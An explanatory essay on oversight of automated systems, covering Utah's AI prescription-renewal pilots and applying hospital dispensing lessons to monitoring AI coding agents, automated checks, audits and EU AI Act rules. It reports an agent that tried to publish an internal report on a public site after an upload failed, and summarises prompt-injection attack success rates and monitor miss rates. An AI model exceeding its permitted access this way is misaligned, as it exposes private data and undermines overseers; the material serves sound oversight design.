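The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement therefore shows that a doctor would accept the AI's conclusion given the same information, but not that the information was complete or that the renewal was good for the patient.

A May 2026 memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists information the AI may lack. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient received, but they don't reliably include blood test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or notes from a recent hospital stay. For instance, a hospital may have stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy records. If the patient doesn't mention this, the AI will recommend the renewal and the doctor will probably agree. Like the successful barcode scan in San Francisco, the doctor's agreement wouldn't show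 that the drug was safe to give.

Automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate, because the doctors reviewed recommendations the AI had already made. And the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

As with Claude Code's prompts, a high approval rate doesn't show how carefully people checked. Utah's doctors are in a better position than Claude Code's users, because reviewing is their job at that moment rather than an interruption to it, and they did query 9% of the renewals. But the agreement rate can't show how many bad renewals they missed. To estimate that, the state would need to know which renewals were bad, for example from the patients' full medical records.

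A comparison with ordinary renewals is also missing. In many clinics, according to the memo, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already supply up to 30 days of some drugs in an emergency without the prescriber's approval. The AI's 91% is good if two doctors agree on only 90% of ordinary renewals, but poor if they agree on 99%.

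The memo acknowledges that this argument has limits, because a pharmacist or emergency doctor sees the patient face to face, and past records matter most in long-term illness. It recommends that Doctronic ask patients either to share their medical records or to have a free video appointment, and record why any patient declines both. Because neither would be required, the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no regular primary care provider would keep access to the service, although the patients who decline may include some of those whose records matter most.

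The memo is less convincing about the drug list. It argues that full records would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also proposes requiring up-to-date laboratory results before the AI renews two kinds of drug that were on the list, certain blood thinners and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. The state later removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from the list.

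There is even less evidence on patients' health. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The disagreements between the AI and doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is mildly reassuring, but hospital staff report very few of their errors, and a patient at home may not connect a new symptom with a prescription renewal. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

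### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the state on licensing doctors, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that they learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, since the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the one being renewed. Without reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

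The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. The department said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets. It also invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals.

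The reply rebuts the case for stopping phase one, but not the board's wider objection. A doctor's review of every renewal is a good reason to let the pilot continue, but that reason holds only while the review lasts, and the pilot is meant to find out whether the review can end. The board compared the AI with a careful reassessment, which many patients don't get with an ordinary renewal. Neither letter provides evidence on the most useful question, which is whether the AI's renewals are worse than the renewals patients would otherwise get, or than going without the drug while waiting for an appointment.

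Alan Smith, who chairs the board that licenses the profession, said that members were told they had no say, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). He was speaking personally. The state had consulted other doctors, but leaving out the board was a mistake. The state has largely conceded this in practice, as the board now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly and comments on proposals.

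Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises an article in JAMA Health Forum, which found that the system launched with little evidence of how well it worked. The main study in Doctronic's proposal compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care appointments, and their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

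The same article warned that patients might lose a useful reason to see a doctor, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for check-ups. The limit on consecutive renewals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The article also criticized the state for planning no independent evaluation or publication of results. That criticism is now partly out of date, because the state has since published the five-month results and begun its own review.

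Responsibility for harm was also unclear, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice. The May memo proposed deleting that clause. The state now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that every prescription must carry a licensed doctor's name. Naming a doctor makes it easier to assign responsibility, but in phase three that doctor would usually not have seen the prescription.

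### The present phase and the October 2026 expansion

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the launch, which would be around August 2026. A month earlier, the company had told the Associated Press that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement's initial 12 months ended in October 2026. The state can grant up to two one-year extensions. According to its FAQ, the agreement does not continue automatically, and the office decides whether to extend it.

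Other pilots have followed. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one with Legion Health that also begins with a doctor reviewing the first 250 requests. Its AI must pass patients to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, and it is not allowed to renew antipsychotics.

Utah officials presented a larger expansion at a news conference on 5 October 2026. The state had signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Three new pilots could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). One, by August AI, covers routine renewals, and another,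 by Expect Fitness, designs pelvic floor exercises for women.

The third pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI writes first-time prescriptions. Nolla Health's app assesses acne from photographs and a patient's answers, then chooses from a list of approved creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week.

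With a renewal, a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, whereas Nolla's AI makes the initial choice itself. Yet it can start prescribing without advance review after fewer patients than Doctronic's AI can. The lower risk partly justifies this, since a wrongly chosen acne cream is much less dangerous than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. The app also excludes children, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

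Some of the state's rules for this kind of pilot are stricter than Doctronic's. In the first stage, two independent doctors must both approve each prescription, whereas Doctronic's 97% figure counted renewals that either of two doctors found appropriate. To advance, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. After a severe adverse event, humans must again review every prescription.

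Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app may count as a medical device under federal law and so could need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. If the FDA required approval for such systems, Utah's agreements would not protect them, and patients who relied on an AI for renewals would need a doctor again.

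## Designing monitoring, fallback and human checks for AI agents

Hospital experience can guide the design of checks on AI agents only if checking failed in hospitals for reasons that also apply to agents. The argument that it did has four premises:

1. After machines took over dispensing, the people who stayed on as checkers missed many errors and often bypassed the checks.
2. The main causes lay in their situation: a lot of routine work, rare errors, little time and machines that were usually right.
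3. People who supervise AI agents are in much the same situation.
4. Agents do not differ from dispensing machines in ways that would make the hospitals' remedies useless.

Strong evidence shows that hospital checks often failed. Nurses checking alone missed a third of the planted errors even in a simulation, and Dutch nurses deviated from the scanning procedure for most doses.

The evidence about causes is weaker, partly because the experiments on medicines did not vary how rare the errors were. Psychologists have varied the rarity of targets in visual search experiments, in which people look for something such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites one in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports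 that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one. Reading a computer command is a different task, but rarity probably makes errors harder to catch there too.

Programmers using Claude Code are in a similar position to nurses at a busy dispensing cabinet. According to Anthropic, permission prompts can require them to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. The comparison fits Utah's doctors less well, because reviewing renewals is their job.

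### How agents differ from dispensing machines

The claim that AI agents are similar enough to dispensing machines for these lessons to apply needs the most qualification. A dispensing machine has a narrow task, and a barcode scan can confirm that the drug matches the order, but no such scan can confirm that an agent did what a user meant by "clean up this project". Designers can make an agent's work somewhat easier to check by narrowing its task. For example, if an agent may renew a prescription only at the existing dose, ordinary software can check that the new dose matches the old one.

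Agents also devise their own workarounds, so an organisation that uses them has to monitor the agents for these as well as its staff. When a dispensing cabinet cannot open a drawer, any workaround comes from the nurse. But when an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent itself tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked it.

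An agent's errors can vary from one run to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try.

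The test consisted of questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures probably overstate how unreliable models are in general. It also used single questions rather than agents, which have more chances to go wrong in a long task. Still, a single acceptance test is worth less for an agent than for a dispensing cabinet, because an agent may later fail a test it passed before launch, while a cabinet that releases the right drug for an order today will do so tomorrow unless somebody changes its stock or settings.

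Other errors recur, as they do with a badly stocked cabinet. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that examined 247 students on their programming exercises. Students filed 23 grade appeals, 13 of which came from one recurring error. Running the same task several times will reveal errors that vary between runs but may miss an error the agent makes every time, so reviewers also need to compare the results with an outside record.

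Unlike a dispensing cabinet, an AI agent can also generate arguments for its mistakes. This is a reason for caution, although researchers have hardly tested whether it makes errors harder to catch.

Unlike dispensing cabinets, AI agents face prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Anthropic models running in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, so it is hard to tell from these results how much protection it adds. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and about 6% when OpenAI's automated reviewer was on. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

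The most useful difference between medication dispensing and AI agents is that software can do much of the checking of an agent's work. It can log every action, rerun a task and apply the same rule to the last action of the day as to the first.

These differences make hospital error rates a poor guide to how often agents will fail. The findings about checkers apply better to agents, because people with limited time and attention still do the checking.

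### Ten harmful actions among 10,000

Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The catch rates in Anthropic's coding experiment, applied to these 10 actions, give:

Human review alone: 10 × 143 ÷ 1,053 = 1.4 stopped

Automated check alone: 10 × 937 ÷ 1,053 = 8.9 stopped

Both, where either can block: 10 × 943 ÷ 1,053 = 9.0 stopped

Adding human approval of every action to the automated check stops about 0.06 more harmful actions a day, or one every 17 or 18 days. If each approval takes five seconds, people spend nearly 14 hours a day on them:

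10,000 × 5 seconds ≈ 14 hours a day

14 hours × 17.5 days ≈ 240 hours for each extra harmful action stopped

Spending 240 hours on this could be worthwhile if the action would have destroyed a company's main database, but people would probably prevent more harm by spending those hours on a few risky actions.

The result also depends on whether people can overrule the automated check. At the 0.4% false alarm rate from Anthropic's earlier test, the check would block about 40 harmless actions a day along with the 8.9 harmful ones. A person may have to review these blocked actions, of which nearly one in five would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. But testers in the experiment approved 800 of the 937 commands that the automated check blocked. If people could overrule any block and approved harmful actions at the same rate, the combination would stop only 1.3 harmful actions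 a day, slightly fewer than human review alone. People would probably look more carefully at an action that the check had already blocked, but the doctor and pharmacist in San Francisco both got alerts on the antibiotic order and proceeded anyway.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The 10 harmful actions are as easy to recognise as the dangerous commands in the experiment, and equally serious.
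- The organisation's staff review prompts about as carefully as the paid testers did.
- Catch rates stay the same all day.
- The automated check judges this organisation's work as well as it judged the test commands.

Staff who know their own projects might catch more than 1.4 dangerous commands a day. But testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught only about 5% of them, which would be 0.5 a day. The automated check missed 17% of the real cases in Anthropic's smaller test, and at that rate it would catch 8.3 a day instead of 8.9. With any of these changes, the automated check would still catch far more than staff, although staff who read every prompt carefully could catch more than the check.

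### Prompts, overrides and separate information

An organisation can use people's limited attention better by asking them to approve only actions that are hard to undo. If 200 of the 10,000 actions are hard to undo, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones, people would read 200 prompts instead of 10,000, and one in 25 would be for a harmful action.

The visual search experiments and the decline over long sessions suggest that people would then catch a larger share. The support is moderate because neither Anthropic's experiment nor the medical ones tested whether fewer prompts improve detection. The organisation also has to identify the irreversible actions correctly, and only the automated check could catch the other two harmful actions.

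A firm block is better than a prompt for the few actions that have almost no legitimate use, because anyone with a legitimate use will look for a way around it. Anthropic's automated check is designed never to approve a category of actions that includes sending secrets outside the organisation. Users who want to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The hospital in San Francisco had decided against a firm block on extreme doses.

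People will still override checks, so the organisation should log each override with its reason and review the log by cause. There is fairly good evidence for looking at causes, since hospital wards can have the same override rate for very different reasons, but little evidence that the reviews reduce harm.

Asking users to explain every override may not work well. American nurses chose "won't scan" as the reason for most of their scan overrides, which may have hidden some shortcuts. With agents, software can record what the user was doing and how long the approval had been waiting, and a reviewer can interview a few users. If many people override the same block, the rule is probably wrong, unless they do it only when approvals are slow, in which case the organisation needs faster approvals.

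Some overrides are too broad to leave in place. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends users' standing permissions for whole programming languages but keeps narrower ones, because commands covered by the broad permissions would otherwise skip the automated check. Hospitals do something similar when they shorten a cabinet's override list, although one hospital detected no effect from its list.

A check also needs information that the agent did not supply. Otherwise it may repeat the agent's mistake, as the barcode scan in San Francisco repeated the mistake in the order. For a prescription renewal, this information could be the patient's recent test results or hospital notes. To check whether an agent is about to publish private code, software can look up whether the destination is public.

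Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides some direct evidence for this. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic then improved its check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

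This evidence offers moderate support because Anthropic also made other improvements and the attacks were artificial. The hospital accidents show the danger of shared information more vividly, but they can't show how much separate information would help.

### Planted test errors

An organisation can measure how well its checkers work by giving them known errors to find. Airports routinely do this with software that adds recorded images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a screener raises an alarm, the system immediately shows whether the threat was one of the added images.

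Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of the items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the planted images was associated with 48% higher odds of finding a real item. This is good evidence that planted errors measure a real ability, at least when they resemble real errors.

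Scoring an individual screener usefully takes many tests. At first, about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison, in which 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. By the end of the study, screeners were finding about 90% of the planted images, and an equally reliable comparison took 189 tests per screener. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images before scores get that high, and giving each person more tests before an airport uses their score to require retraining.

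Measuring each checker's catch rate with planted errors conflicts with the advice to keep prompts few. If 2% of prompts are planted, a checker needs 5,000 prompts to meet 100 planted errors. That takes 50 working days at 100 prompts a day, but about four years at five a day. An organisation with few prompts should therefore measure teams rather than individuals. Planting one error for each of 100 people would measure the group's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish 14% from 80%.

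It is less certain that planted errors make people better checkers. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In the last of four experiments, students found 74.4% of the unplanted targets when the researchers also planted some, and 68.7% when they did not. But when the researchers planted only one of two kinds of target, students got no better at finding the other kind. Planting commands that delete files may therefore do little to help programmers notice a leaked password.

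Chen and Howe got less encouraging results from a simulation of breast screening. They compared one reader who saw many planted targets with two readers who saw none, so that each person had about the same workload. With planted targets, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets was about the same. The experiment had only 14 first readers, but it suggests that planted errors can make people more willing to object without making them better at judging when they should. There is therefore good evidence for using planted errors to measure checkers' performance, but mixed evidence that they improve it.

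Planted errors in software can be harmless, as they were in Anthropic's experiment. But a test system must withdraw a planted prescription before it reaches a pharmacy, whatever the checker decides.

### Audits and the withdrawal of review

Of all these measures, auditing a sample of actions instead of counting reported incidents has the strongest evidence from hospitals, where observers found thousands of errors that nobody had reported. Complaints about an agent can be just as incomplete. Few students in *Explain Your Code* would appeal against a grade that was too high, though they had good reason to appeal against a low one.

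A random audit is still a poor way to find rare errors. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none:

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

A random sample would need about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of including even one harmful action. In the example with 200 irreversible actions, auditors could do better by reviewing all 200 and a random 300 of the rest. Those 500 reviews would include about eight harmful actions on average, compared with 0.5 in a fully random sample of the same size. The random 300 are still necessary because they can reveal harm among actions that the organisation wrongly thought were safe.

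An organisation can withdraw advance review in stages as evidence accumulates. If reviewers find no harmful action in *n* reviews, the true rate is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*, but only if the reviewers would have caught every one. If they catch a share *c* of the harmful actions, the limit becomes:

3 ÷ (*n* × *c*)

If reviewers who catch every harmful action find none in 3,000 reviews, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is 0.1%, or one in 1,000. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful actions, the limit is 0.2%. An organisation can estimate the share its reviewers catch by planting errors, and it should do this before treating their approval as evidence that the agent is safe.

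The number of clean reviews to require depends on how much harm an error does before somebody can correct it. In *Explain Your Code*, staff did not review grades before the system recorded them, and teaching assistants handled appeals afterwards. Running the examinations took about 40 hours of a teaching assistant's time over the semester, plus two to three hours per exercise to review the topics. Human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for the examining alone. Checking afterwards was reasonable because staff could correct a wrong grade for every affected student, as they did with the recurring error. A medication error is harder to correct once the patient has taken the wrong drug.

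Review should also resume automatically when conditions change. Claude Code already returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. High-stakes work should do the same when the underlying model changes, because clean reviews of the old model are weaker evidence about the new one. Withdrawing review in stages follows from the statistics and is common sense, but neither the hospital studies nor the AI pilots compared it with other ways of reducing review.

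### Rehearsing the fallback

Hospital outages provide strong evidence for having a fallback, but weaker evidence for any particular way of rehearsing it. Staff at Penn Medicine who had practised on paper helped colleagues who had not, but no study measured whether drills reduced errors.

To rehearse for an agent outage, an organisation could give a day of the agent's real work to the people or backup model that would take over. It should measure how long they take and how many mistakes they make, so that a clinic that needs two extra pharmacists finds out before an outage. The rehearsal should also start partway through the agent's work, because an agent may stop after sending only half of a batch of prescription renewals. Whoever takes over must know which renewals were sent. Otherwise some patients will get two prescriptions and others none, much as a nurse may repeat a dose that was recorded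 only on paper.

### The case against adding friction

The main objection to added checks is that they delay useful work and that people who find them annoying will bypass them. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more code changes. The difference may partly reflect who chooses auto mode, and more changes are not necessarily better ones, but fewer interruptions very likely save time. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. In hospitals, slow or difficult scanning was linked to nearly every kind of workaround.

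Adding checks can reduce protection if it leads more people to turn them off. Suppose people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompts are on, and a quarter of sessions run with prompts off. They catch about 10% overall. If the organisation adds prompts and half of sessions then run with them off, the share caught falls to about 7%, even if users who keep the prompts on are as careful as before.

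Delay can also do harm. A patient may run out of a blood pressure drug while a doctor reviews an appropriate renewal, just as a patient in pain may wait for a pharmacist. An organisation that counts the errors its checks prevent but not the harm from the delays they cause will add too many checks.

This objection applies strongly to approving every action but much less to audits and logs, which don't interrupt anyone. Automated checks are in between, since they would block about 40 harmless actions a day in the example with 10,000 actions. Planted errors and fallback rehearsals take staff time too, but the organisation can decide how much. For irreversible actions, a short delay is usually worth accepting, provided somebody is available to approve them. If approval takes hours, users will look for a way around it, as nurses did when pharmacists were slow.

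### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

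- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The article does not require a person to approve every action, so it leaves room for automated checks and sampling. The requirement for a safe state matters particularly for agents, because stopping one halfway through a task can leave records inconsistent. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Requiring separate confirmation is important, since nurses at one children's hospital did only 1% of their required double checks independently.

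Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these safeguards. The Australian medical students knew that their software's alerts were sometimes wrong, but still missed most of the dangerous drugs when the alerts were wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This criticism seems fair for context, because a provider cannot control how many cases a hospital gives each reviewer. The Act does, though, separately require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

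The oversight duty was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. From 2 August 2028, it will also apply to AI that is, or is part of, certain regulated products, which can include medical devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay largely to late technical standards and a need for more guidance. An ordinary coding agent probably falls into neither group, so the duty may never cover some of the agents that people use most.

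Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change. If they don't, a company could launch an agent in November 2027 and replace its model every few months without ever having to meet the oversight requirements.
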